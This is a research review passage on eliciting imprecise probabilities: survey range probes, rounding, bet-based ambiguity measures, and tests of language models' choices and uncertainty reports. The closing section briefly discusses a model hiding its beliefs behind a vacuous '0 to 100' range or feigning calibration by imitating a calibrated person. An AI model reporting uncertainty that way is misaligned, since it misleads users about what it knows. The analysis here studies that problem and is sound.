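The 206 people who had put their chance of dementia at 0 provide a better check, because asking them to suppose they won't get dementia should tell most of them nothing new. Yet among those asked about insurance, the share giving imprecise answers fell from 32 percent to 17 percent or less. About a quarter of the 206 had said that their 0 was approximate, so the supposition did give them new information. They are unlikely to account for the whole fall, so some of the gain in precision probably came from hearing a similar question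 again.

### What people mean by "50"

Answers of exactly 50 percent have bothered survey researchers for decades. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, tabulated answers to the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014. The share of 50s ranged from 2 percent, on a question about receiving $2,500 from other people, to 34 percent, on whether the stock market would rise over the next year. Many people may really think the stock market is about as likely to rise as not, so the share alone does not show what they meant.

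Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some respondents use "50" as a stand-in for the phrase "fifty-fifty", by which they may mean "who knows" rather than a probability of 50%. If so, people who first answer 50 should be especially likely to switch to a range, and their ranges should be especially wide.

On a rival account, the *modal response hypothesis*, respondents have a second-order probability distribution in mind and report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to its peak. A person whose distribution peaks at 5 percent but stretches up to 40 would answer "0". Answers of 0 and 100 would then be heavily rounded too, and could hide as much uncertainty as answers of 50.

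The dementia module provides evidence on both ideas.

| Group after probing | First said 0 (206 people) | First said 50 (233 people) | Everyone else (816 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 73.3% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| Rounded | 8.3% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Imprecise | 15.5% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Unclassified | 2.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

People who began with 50 were no more likely to be imprecise than everyone else. The last column includes people who started with a range or "don't know", which raises its imprecise share. Among people whose first answer was a number other than 0 or 50, the share was between 46 and 49 percent, about the same as among those who began with 50. Both groups' ranges had a median width of 20 points. As for the modal response hypothesis, almost three quarters of the people who answered 0 said they meant exactly 0, which is hard to reconcile with heavy rounding.

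Some respondents who answered 50 may still have meant "who knows." The interviewer asked whether the number was exact, not how much the person knew. These respondents could have called 50 exact because no other number expressed their view better, and their answers would then look the same as those of people who had weighed the evidence and arrived at even odds.

*What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes a more direct question that the survey asked in 2008. People who answered 50 on the stock market had to say whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were unsure about the chances. Researchers then left the unsure people out of their analysis. Gouret objects that this treats 50 as the only suspicious answer.

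Gouret's own method is to check for contradictions between a person's answers. In the Survey of Economic Expectations from 1999 to 2001, interviewers asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts it could be worth in a year. Then they asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. For a person who named $600 and $1,100, the first of the four was $500. Since this person had said $600 was the lowest possible value, they should answer at or near 100 percent. An answer of 50 suggests that the person had no settled belief or gave the question no thought.

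By this test, at least 65 percent of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up at most 70 percent of all uninformative answers, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking multiples of 5 or 10. A researcher who discards only the 50s therefore loses some real beliefs and keeps many uninformative answers.

Kleinjans and van Soest (2014) found less reason to treat answers of 50 percent as uninformative. In their statistical model of answers to the Health and Retirement Study, rounding could explain almost all of the 50s for three of the four questions they examined. But the model assumes that only 50s can be uninformative, which Gouret's results contradict.

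The subjects of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Older people can draw on relatives' histories and their own memory lapses when thinking about dementia, but many people have no basis for forecasting a mutual fund. A 50 could therefore mean "who knows" more often in answers about stocks, though researchers would have to ask each respondent what they meant to find out.

In *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, Hudomiet and Willis (2013) tried to recover second-order beliefs without asking for them. They assumed the modal response hypothesis and used people's answers about their chances of survival to estimate how unsure each person was about those chances. Expectations from 2002 closely matched deaths up to 2010, and the model outperformed the ones researchers typically used. These results are good evidence about people's average expectations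 but much weaker evidence about the estimated spread around them, because two distributions with the same average predict the same number of deaths. The spread depends on how the model interprets answers of 0, 50 and 100, and the dementia module casts doubt on that interpretation, at least for 0.

### Rounding as a clue to imprecision

Most surveys never ask whether a number was exact, so researchers have looked for signs of imprecision in the numbers themselves. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed that people may round to keep an answer simple, even when their belief is precise, or to signal that they have only partial knowledge. They also ran an exploratory test in another survey, the American Life Panel, which asked people about their longevity and let them answer with ranges. The dementia module's probes were developed from that test.

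Their main method infers a person's rounding habits from many answers. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 is probably rounding heavily, so their 50 could mean almost anything in the middle of the scale. A 50 should be read as a narrower range when it comes from a person who says 35 and 85 elsewhere, because that person seems to round less.

Giustinelli and colleagues extended this to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, with an average of 107 answers per person. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5 percent did the reverse. The researchers therefore inferred separate rounding habits for the middle (25 to 75) and for the two tails. For example, a person who answered 5, 85, 30 and 60 to questions about money rounds to the nearest 5, or more finely, in the tails, and to the nearest 10, or more finely, in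 the middle. The 60 becomes a range of 55 to 65, and the 85 a range of roughly 82 to 88.

Rounding habits were fairly stable, with about four in five people staying in the same rounding category or moving to a neighboring one between one wave and the next. That makes it reasonable to pool a person's answers over the years, but it also suggests that rounding is partly a way of speaking that people bring to every question. The response format can also force people to round. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, respondents in India showed how likely they thought they were to survive to a given age by putting up to 10 beans on a plate, so they could answer only to the nearest 10 percent.

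Ranges inferred from how people round also tend to be too narrow to capture imprecise beliefs. An answer rounded to the nearest 10 can represent any belief within a 10-point range. In the dementia module, 69 percent of the people who gave a number and then a range chose a range wider than 10 points.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has asked people why they round. In its monthly household survey, respondents divide 100 percent among possible rates of inflation over the next year. In July 2024, anyone who had given a multiple of five was told so and had to pick the main reason from a list. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) analyzes 2,174 replies.

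| Main reason for rounding | Share |
|---|---|
| The rounded values are my actual expectations | 41.1% |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1% |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2% |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6% |
| Other reasons, including not knowing the concepts | 14.0% |

Only one in seven German respondents gave uncertainty as their reason. In the dementia module, about seven in ten people who said they had rounded their first number turned out to be imprecise. The two questions lead to different answers because the German respondents could choose only one reason, even if they were uncertain and also wanted to keep things simple, and they could not replace their numbers with ranges. Dovern and Glas compare their 41 percent with 49 percent in the dementia module, but the 49 percent combines the exact and rounded groups. Only 35 percent of people in that module called their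 first number exact.

Dovern and Glas found that people who said they rounded because they were uncertain did not give more spread-out forecasts. Their inflation forecasts had an average standard deviation practically the same as the overall 1.64 percentage points. The average was about 0.4 points higher among people who said they did not know the concept of probability. Overall, people who rounded more gave more spread-out forecasts, so rounding is related to uncertainty even though few people give that as their reason.

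Dovern and Glas conclude that researchers should be cautious about treating rounding as a measure of uncertainty. Their result is less informative about ambiguity, because the standard deviation measures how widely a respondent's probabilities are spread across inflation outcomes. One respondent can be quite sure of a spread-out forecast, while another might put all the probability on "2 to 4 percent" with little confidence in that answer. "Uncertain about my answer" fits the second respondent better, but the standard deviation doesn't measure that kind of uncertainty.

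### Personal style and question format

If the width of a range reflects evidence, people with more information about an event should give narrower ranges for its probability. Pickett, Loughran and Bushway (2015), in *On the Measurement and Properties of Ambiguity in Probabilistic Expectations*, tested this with 926 volunteers in a web survey. After stating a probability, some gave a range they were confident contained the true probability, and others described in words how sure they were. Both follow-ups produced an ambiguity score.

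The two kinds of score behaved alike, which should ease worries that ranges are too hard for the public. But neither was strongly related to how much relevant information people had been exposed to. Scores were also correlated across seemingly unrelated events, so a volunteer who was vague about one event tended to be vague about others.

This suggests that the width of a range depends partly on the person giving it. Some people may hedge more, or take "confident" to require a wider margin. The long-term care answers do not contradict this, because they come from the same people with and without an extra piece of information. A person's ranges could narrow as they learn more, even if those ranges are always wider than a neighbor's. So a change in one person's ranges is easier to interpret than a difference between two people.

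A comparison of two ways to ask about inflation shows that the format also matters. Both ask for a probability distribution over inflation rates, so they measure uncertainty about inflation rather than uncertainty about a probability. In the first, respondents divide 100 percent among ten *bins*, which run from deflation of 12 percent or more to inflation of 12 percent or more. In the second, which uses *scenarios*, they give a low, a medium and a high rate of inflation and say how likely each is.

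Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, asked the same American households both sets of questions in November 2020. The first two rows of the table show averages that limit the influence of extreme answers.

| | Bins | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Standard deviation of a household's forecast | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |
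| Average probability of deflation | up to 33.5% | 1.3% |

The same people appeared almost three times as uncertain with bins as with scenarios. The ranges of inflation that a household treated as possible under the two methods overlapped by only 35 percent on average, and fewer than 5 percent of households gave the same lower and upper limits under both. The overlap for unemployment was a little under 60 percent.

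The bins seem to have suggested outcomes that people would not have thought of themselves. Half of the bins describe falling prices, and 29 percent of respondents gave some probability to every bin, including deflation of more than 12 percent, which the United States last saw in 1921. When people had to name their own scenarios, almost nobody mentioned deflation. But about a quarter of respondents in effect named a single rate of inflation in their scenarios, and so reported no uncertainty. Boctor and colleagues lean toward scenarios, mainly because they neither suggest outcomes nor limit how extreme those outcomes can be. Their data cannot show which method came closer to what people believed, because nobody observes beliefs directly.

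### Whether the probe creates the range

The same problem affects the dementia module. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the answer after probing is the person's true belief and that the first number is a hasty, error-prone version of it. They say they cannot verify this but call it a reasonable working assumption. If it is right, almost half of older Americans hold imprecise beliefs about dementia, and anyone using their first numbers to predict who will buy insurance will make mistakes. If it is wrong, the interviewer's probing may have created some of the imprecision.

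Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31 percent chose a range that excluded that number. In 15 percent of cases, the number was more than 10 points outside the range. Rounding might turn 42 into 40 or 50, but it does not easily explain why someone who believes the chance is 30 to 40 percent would first answer 60. People with gaps that large either changed their minds or were careless at least once.

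The people who volunteered a range were much more consistent. When the interviewer asked 78 of them for a single number, only 9 percent picked one outside their range. But they had chosen to start with a range, and they may have been unusually comfortable with probabilities. Picking a number inside a range just stated is also easier than building a range around a number just called approximate. The gap between 31 and 9 percent is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of question order.

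Precise answers after probing are not clearly more accurate either. The interviewer asked people who had rounded to answer again without rounding, and 180 gave a second number. Of these, 32 percent repeated their first number, and 161 still gave a multiple of 10. Some of the 161 may have believed that the chance was exactly, say, 30 percent, but it seems more likely that most were still rounding.

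The researchers also find that first answers overstated small probabilities and understated large ones. For example, the 12 people who ended at 80 percent had started at 62 percent on average. This would happen if the second answer were the true belief and the first were pulled toward the middle, but it would also happen if both answers contained random errors. Many people with unusually high second answers will have erred upward that time, so their first answers will tend to be lower.

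The wording of the probe is the strongest reason for doubt. Interviewers explained what a range was with three examples: "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent". The published counts show how often people gave exactly these ranges after first giving a single number.

| Range | People | Average first number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 (an example) | 120 | 21 |
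| 20 to 30 | 19 | 30 |
| 30 to 40 (an example) | 63 | 43 |
| 40 to 50 | 14 | 46 |
| 80 to 100 (an example) | 10 | 62 |

Together, the three examples account for 193 of the 442 ranges, or 44 percent. "Less than 20 percent" is a natural answer for an unlikely illness, so some of those 120 people would probably have given it anyway. The popularity of 30 to 40, which was more than three times as common as either neighboring range, is harder to explain. For all three examples, the average first number lies outside the range. Many respondents seem to have picked the example closest to their view, or the one they remembered, instead of working out their own endpoints.

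The interviewer's example ranges cast more doubt on the reported endpoints and widths than on the finding that many people are imprecise. A person with no exact number in mind may repeat one of the examples because it is close enough. But the median width of 20 points is also the width of two of the three examples, so it could reflect the script as much as people's beliefs about dementia.

Answering earlier questions may also have taught people to use ranges. Only a handful gave a range as their first answer to the opening question about long-term care. About 80 did on the dementia question, after the probes had shown them that ranges were acceptable. They may have had imprecise beliefs all along and only then learned that they could report them, or they may have picked up a new way of answering, and both would produce the same data.

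Surveys can avoid the probes by letting people give a range from the start. *Capturing richer information* examines this format and argues that it separates uncertain respondents from neutral ones, although both might choose the midpoint of an ordinary scale. Other researchers infer ambiguity from choices between bets instead of asking for ranges.

A randomized comparison would test the module more decisively. Interviewers could offer some respondents a range immediately and others only after they gave a number, and could vary the examples from person to person. Giustinelli and colleagues considered randomizing the order but noted that it would leave fewer people answering each version. If "30 to 40" became rare once interviewers stopped suggesting it, the endpoints would deserve little trust, though the share of people who decline to call any single number exact might be much more reliable.

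## Inferring ambiguity from choices between bets

Respondents who repeat an interviewer's example range may have no clear endpoints of their own. Instead of asking for endpoints, researchers can infer them from choices between bets. People with money at stake have a reason to choose carefully. But their choices depend on their preferences as well as their beliefs, so someone who dislikes ambiguity can make the same choices as someone who thinks the event is unlikely.

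### Matching probabilities

Suppose a respondent can choose between two bets that each pay $100. One pays if the home team wins tomorrow, and the other pays if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The respondent will probably bet on the team if the urn has 5 red balls, and on the urn if it has 95. At some number in between, the two bets seem equally good. The share of red balls at that point is the *matching probability* of a home win.

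Both bets have the same prize, so it doesn't matter how much the respondent values $100 or dislikes risk. If the respondent has a precise belief and maximizes expected utility, the matching probability is that belief. A respondent with a probability range has to weigh its two ends somehow. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, work mainly with a rule called α-maxmin:

matching probability = α × lower probability + (1 − α) × upper probability

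The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses the respondent's ambiguity attitude. At α = 1, the respondent judges every bet by its lower probability, a cautious rule known as maxmin. At α = 0.5, the respondent uses the midpoint of the range.

The rule can explain a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. No single probability fits both choices, because one implies that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn and the other implies the same for blue. Under the rule, if the range for each color is 0 to 100 percent, a bet on either color in the unknown urn is worth 1 − α, which is less than the known urn's 0.5 whenever α is above 0.5.

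The same person may seek ambiguity when the chance of winning is low. Suppose each urn can hold balls of ten colors, and the known urn has equal numbers of each. A bet on one color is worth 0.1 in the known urn and still 1 − α in the unknown one. Someone with an α of 0.8 values the unknown bet at 0.2 and therefore prefers it. Experiments have typically found some ambiguity seeking at low probabilities.

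### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose that, in a sport without draws, the respondent's matching probability is 40 percent for a home win and 40 percent for a home loss. These add up to only 80 percent, so they can't both be precise beliefs. But several combinations of probability range and attitude toward ambiguity would produce them.

| Range for a home win | α | Matching probability, win | Matching probability, loss |
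|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 percent | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30 to 70 percent | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 100 percent | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the second row, for example, 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40, and the calculation for a loss is the same because the range for a loss is also 30 to 70. In the last row, the respondent's belief excludes nothing.

A little algebra shows what the choices do reveal. If the range has midpoint *m* and width *w*, the formula becomes

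matching probability of a win = *m* − (α − ½)*w*

matching probability of a loss = (1 − *m*) − (α − ½)*w*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2*m* − 1, which determines the midpoint. Adding them gives 1 − (2α − 1)*w*, so the shortfall from 1 is the product (2α − 1)*w*, which is always 0.2 in the table. More bets on the same event and its complement won't separate the width from the attitude. If α is 0.5, the product is zero for every width, and someone who knows nothing about the match makes the same choices as someone certain that the chance is 50 percent.

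### Indices from three events

The economist Aurélien Baillon and co-authors use choices about several events. Take a football match that can end in a win, a draw or a loss. The experimenter finds matching probabilities for each outcome and for each pair of outcomes, such as "win or draw", and averages them to get *s* for single outcomes and *c* for pairs. Two indices summarize the results:

ambiguity aversion: *b* = 1 − *c* − *s*

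insensitivity: *a* = 1 − 3(*c* − *s*)

For a person with precise beliefs who maximizes expected utility, *s* is 1/3 and *c* is 2/3, so both indices are zero. Someone who finds a bet on two outcomes no better than a bet on one has an insensitivity of 1.

Inferring a range from the indices requires an assumption about the credal set. If the set consists of one precise distribution mixed with a fixed share of complete ignorance, every event has a range of the same width, *a* equals that width, and α = ½(*b*/*a* + 1). The indices can then distinguish two respondents with the widths and attitudes in the first two rows above.

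| | Width 20 points, α = 1 | Width 40 points, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes, *s* | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| Pairs of outcomes, *c* | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Ambiguity aversion, *b* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Insensitivity, *a* | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues object that this assumes a precise distribution underlies the imprecise belief, which is least plausible where imprecision matters most. The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful, since a student may be quite sure that few candidates fail an exam badly but much less sure how many do moderately well.

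### Matching an event to an ambiguous urn

Their own method makes the urn ambiguous too. The respondent learns that at least *r* of 100 balls are red and at least *b* are blue, but nothing about the colors of the rest, so the chance of red ranges from *r* to 100 − *b* percent. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the respondent indifferent both between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue. If the same α applies to the event and the urn, the event's probability range must match the range for red, unless α is exactly 0.5.

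The matching urn for the respondent with a range of 30 to 70 percent has at least 30 balls of each color. The respondent with a range of 40 to 60 percent and an α of 1 would value a bet on red from that urn at only 0.30 and a bet on the match at 0.40, so they would rather bet on the match. Their matching urn has at least 40 balls of each color.

The method depends on people treating ambiguity about urns the same way they treat ambiguity about everything else. Someone with an α of 0.9 for sports and 0.7 for urns would match a sports bet whose probability they put at 40 to 60 percent with an urn bet whose range is 30 to 70 percent, so the experimenter would infer a range twice as wide as the true one. Abdellaoui and colleagues regard α as a preference that stays the same across different kinds of bets, a common assumption in economics.

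In the experiments, a computer offered pairs of bets for up to 12 rounds to narrow down the urn. A slider with two cursors then showed the choices these answers implied, and respondents could correct them. One randomly selected choice counted for payment, and a winning bet paid €20. In all, 233 students in France completed one of three experiments, which took about an hour each.

In the first, 101 students bet on the color of the next chip from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, after learning the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. For each bag, about half of the students made choices, and the others stated a range on a slider, with no payment for accuracy.

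| Earlier draws | Median width from choices | Median width when stated |
|---|---|---|
| 4, of which 1 green | 48 points | 50 points |
| 20, of which 5 green | 33 | 50 |
| 100, of which 25 green | 10 | 27 |
| 4, of which 2 green | 64 | 50 |
| 20, of which 10 green | 48 | 50 |
| 100, of which 50 green | 10 | 50 |

For 94 of the 101 students, the range inferred from their choices was narrower after 100 draws than after 4, as it should be with more evidence. In 80 percent of cases, the range also contained the probability a Bayesian would calculate from a prior with equal weight on every composition of the bag.

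Abdellaoui and colleagues seem generous in concluding that stated ranges approximate those inferred from choices fairly well in the aggregate. The median stated width was 50 points in five of the six conditions, even after 100 draws, half of them green. The two measures of each student's imprecision were only weakly correlated (0.23). Students may have put less effort into the unpaid slider, but survey respondents answering a question about dementia may also put in little effort.

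The other two experiments used natural events. Eighty students bet on winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney, and 52 business school students bet on other candidates' marks in entrance exams that they too had taken. All but one of these 132 students had some imprecise beliefs. The median student's average width was 23 points for Paris and 28 for Sydney, a difference that could be due to chance. The corresponding widths were 9 points for a mathematics exam and 14 for a text-summary exam with a reputation for unpredictable marking.

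For both exams, widths differed between events, which contradicts the equal-width assumption behind the conversion of Baillon's indices. The Paris temperature results were compatible with that assumption. For the temperatures, the researchers also elicited ordinary matching probabilities and combined them with the ranges to estimate α. The median α was 0.80, so a typical student with a range of 40 to 60 percent would match the event at 44 percent. The index-based formula gave 0.82, but the researchers took the width from their own method instead of estimating it from matching probabilities, so the agreement is a weaker check than it appears.

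### Bisection and stated inflation forecasts

Choices can also yield a complete distribution. In the Bundesbank discussion paper *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025) ask for the lowest and highest inflation rates a respondent considers possible. They then split this interval repeatedly and ask which part is more likely to contain next year's rate.

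A respondent who answers "0 to 20 percent" first judges whether the rate is more likely to be above 10 percent or at most 10 percent. If the higher part seems more likely, the next split is at 15. If the respondent then picks the lower part twice, the next splits are at 12.5 and 11.25. These two splits are less than 1.5 points apart, so the procedure stops and takes 11.25 percent as the median. Splitting each side in the same way gives the quartiles, and the respondent never has to state a probability.

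The researchers compared bisection with bins in surveys of 811 people in the United Kingdom and 4,018 in the United States. In the American survey, the bisection group put 4 percent of the probability on deflation, and the bins group put 17 percent. When respondents saw the chance of deflation that their answers implied, 56 percent of the bisection group called it about right, compared with 46 percent of the bins group.

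Since nobody can observe what people truly believe about inflation, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also ran a laboratory test with a known answer. Participants saw 20 numbers from a set of 100 and described their beliefs about another draw. Bisection came closer than the bins to the true mean and spread. The bins overstated the chance of a negative number by 11 percentage points, while bisection understated it by 3 points for a symmetric set and by almost 10 for a skewed one.

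However, bisection can't detect ambiguity. Under α-maxmin, a respondent who compares an event with its complement picks the one whose probability range has the higher midpoint. The respondent's attitude to ambiguity and the width of the range affect both sides equally, so they cancel out. Someone whose range for "above 11.25 percent" is 30 to 70 percent ends up with the same median as someone who puts the chance at exactly 50 percent. Participants in the surveys also received a fixed fee, so their pay didn't depend on their choices, as it would in a betting experiment.

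Ordinary forecasts may also depend on people's attitudes to ambiguity. In *Survey-based expectations and uncertainty attitudes*, Vinogradov, Lamla and Makhlouf (2024) analyzed about 18,000 responses from the American public. Until 2019, they used Ellsberg's two-color choice to identify ambiguity-averse people. In 2022, they compared the lowest prices at which people would sell two lottery tickets, one with a 50 percent chance of winning and one with an unknown chance.

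Ambiguity-averse respondents gave inflation forecasts about 2 percentage points lower on average, although economists usually associate pessimism with higher expectations. The effect ran in opposite directions for low and high forecasts. To explain this, Vinogradov and colleagues suppose that people treat the question as a guessing task and try to avoid large errors. A pessimist who expects low inflation worries that it will turn out much higher and raises the answer, while one who expects high inflation lowers it. Pessimists did expect larger increases in inflation when the researchers looked at expected changes, where much of this bias should cancel. The data are correlational, so other differences between the groups could contribute, but the results give a reason to doubt that a stated forecast reflects only belief.

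### Language models as bettors

All these methods assume that respondents want the prize, have stable preferences, and choose consistently enough for the experimenter to find a point of indifference. People don't always fully meet these conditions. In the temperature experiment, some students' probabilities fell as the threshold rose, although "at most 5 degrees" can't be less likely than "at most 2 degrees".

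Another problem with offering bets to a language model is that it may not value the prize. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, choosing between receiving $20 and $30. The model reasoned that an AI cannot receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered "$30". Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider it hard to justify any particular assumption about what a model values, or to give it credible incentives in a simulation. They designed a test of whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions that requires neither the assumption nor the incentives.

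Tak and colleagues also offered Qwen3-4B, in its reasoning mode, a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning and an otherwise identical bet with an unknown chance. It chose the known bet almost every time, far more consistently than people do. But all the bets were on the same color, and a model that assumed the unknown urn contained less of that color would make the same choices. Only a bet on the other color could distinguish this assumption from ambiguity aversion. The model's apparent ambiguity aversion was also easy to shift. Telling the model to act sad increased it, whereas adding a "sadness" signal to the model's internal activations reduced it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes an Ellsberg question in a battery of tests, but one such question cannot separate the range of probabilities a model considers possible from its attitude toward ambiguity.

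Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring matching probabilities, in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*. They had models choose between a numerical chance of winning and a chance described in words, and looked for the number at which a model picked each option half the time. The table compares some of these switching points with the probabilities people attach to the same words.

| Wording | People | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
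|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 80% | 50% | 5% | 65% |
| Possible | 60% | 4% | 5% | 55% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 4% | 36% | 3% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 30% | 5% | 27% | 22% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3% | 20% | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B treated an "unlikely" chance as four times as good as a "likely" one, and no sensible combination of belief and attitude explains that. GPT-5 mini's answers are more orderly, but they still confound belief with attitude. Its 4 percent for "uncertain" could mean that it reads the word as a 4 percent chance, or equally that it reads it as a range of 0 to 100 percent and has an α of 0.96. Wang and colleagues also told this model not to calculate expected values, so its usual choices may differ.

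Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among Ellsberg-style urns, with about 300 choices at each of five temperature settings. The choices showed how closely each model's behavior followed expected utility, but gave little basis for separating its beliefs from the values it placed on the prizes. The statistical model assumes precise probabilities, so Helzner does not use it to test for ambiguity aversion. In preliminary runs, the order of the options affected the answers, so Helzner varied the order to balance this out.

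Newer models also have inconsistencies. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* covers 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one example, a business has a sales lead with an 80 percent chance of earning $300 and another with a 20 percent chance of earning $1,400. The model recommended the first but put a higher price on the second. Vinogradov and colleagues could measure ambiguity aversion by choices in some years and by prices in others, but the two measures might not agree for models like these.

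Choices may be a worse guide to a model's beliefs than its words. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good, which stayed close to the Bayesian answer. An experimenter who inferred beliefs from the choices alone would have concluded that the images made the models much more optimistic about the risky asset.

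So far, models' choices have not been consistent enough to support a reliable estimate of α or of a range. Most of these experiments used small or older models, and none measured matching probabilities for both an event and its complement. A better test would have a current model choose on behalf of a user with a stated goal, which would give the prize a clear value. It would include bets on and against each event, in fresh conversations and with the options in both orders. If the model then switched from betting on the event to betting on the urn at about the same point each time, researchers could try matching its beliefs to ambiguous urns. They would still need evidence that it handles ambiguity about urns and about other events in the same way. A shortcut is to ask the model for the prices at which it would buy and sell a bet, but those prices can reflect its attitude to ambiguity as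 well as its beliefs.

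## What an honest uncertainty report from a model would match

People can mean three things when they call a model's "30 to 50 percent" honest. They may mean that the range matches whatever plays the role of belief in the model. They may mean that such events happen between 30 and 50 percent of the time. Or they may mean that the report leaves out nothing the model has worked out that would be useful to the user. A report can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

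### Three standards

Suppose a model forecasts many matches in a sport without draws. It gives the home team an 80 percent chance in half of them and a 40 percent chance in the other half.

| What the model reports | How often home teams win | Matches its own state | Matches frequencies | Withholds nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40, without saying that it used only last season's results | 65% and 50% | Yes | No | No |
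| 60 for every match | 80% and 40% | No | Yes | No |
| 40 and 20, half of what it believes | 80% and 40% | No | No | Yes |

The second report is calibrated because home teams win 60 percent of all matches, but it hides which teams are favored. The third gives false numbers, but a user who notices the pattern can double them and recover all the model's information. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) cites a related warning from AI researchers that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which would be a kind of dishonesty.

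The vacuous report, "0 to 100 percent", meets the second standard automatically because no frequency can refute it. A model that firmly believes the home team has a 90 percent chance can still give this report, and it then fails the other two standards. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe the same loophole in logical reasoning, where a model that commits to neither a statement nor its negation never contradicts itself. Their commitment score adds the model's probabilities for the two. Using lower probabilities in that formula gives a score for ranges:

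lower *P*(*A*) + lower *P*(not *A*) = 1 − width of the range

A point report scores 1, "30 to 50" scores 0.8, and the vacuous report, "0 to 100", scores 0. But a low score does not prove concealment, since an honest model with no evidence would also score 0.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want developers to aim for the first standard, which they call faithful uncertainty. They doubt that models can reliably separate their true answers from their false ones. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent. Reporting its own state only requires information the model already has. If it is sure of a wrong answer and says so, they call that an "honest mistake". To apply this standard, researchers have to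 decide what the model's own state is.

### The spread of repeated answers

Yona and colleagues compare a model's stated uncertainty with the answers it gives when asked the same question many times. "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. On this view, a model that names the home team in 60 of 100 runs has a precise belief of 60 percent. One set of answers always yields a single distribution, so imprecision would have to show up in some other way. For example, the share naming the home team might move between 30 and 50 percent as the researcher rewords the question. But the rewording could also be adding noise to a precise belief.

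Keeling and Street point out that the spread of a model's sampled answers depends on settings the user chooses. Changing the temperature from 1 to *T* raises each token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model splits 60 to 40 between two one-token answers at temperature 1, it splits 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and 55 to 45 at temperature 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they see no established mechanism that would make answer frequencies track degrees of belief.

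In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) developed SelfReflect, a measure that tests whether a model can describe the spread of its own answers. They collect 50 answers from a model and obtain a summary such as "most likely Paris, but it could also be Toulouse". Then they hide one word in a fresh answer and have a second model guess it, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary captures the spread, the two sets of guesses should be alike. SelfReflect agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

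The table gives scores for three of the 20 models tested. The scores are averaged over three sets of factual questions and multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better.

| Source of the summary | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | QwQ 32B, a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's single default answer | 91 | 100 | 96 |
| A request to summarize all possible answers | 94 | 113 | 105 |
| The same request, with reasoning first | 96 | 120 | not applicable |
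| 20 sampled answers, which the model then summarizes | 84 | 96 | 90 |

Asking these models to describe their uncertainty worked worse than taking one answer and ignoring the alternatives. For 36 percent of questions, Qwen2.5 72B, after reasoning, wrote a summary that listed several possible answers when its samples contained only one. It seems to have listed answers that sounded plausible rather than answers it was likely to give. The models described the spread of their answers better when they could first read a sample of them.

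The first two standards give different results here. On a set of real search queries, summaries written after reasoning included the true answer 74.1 percent of the time, versus 71.3 percent for the default answer, even though they were generally less faithful to the model's spread. Part of the gain may come from length, since these summaries were about three times as long and had room for more guesses. Summaries of sampled answers did best, at 76.0 percent.

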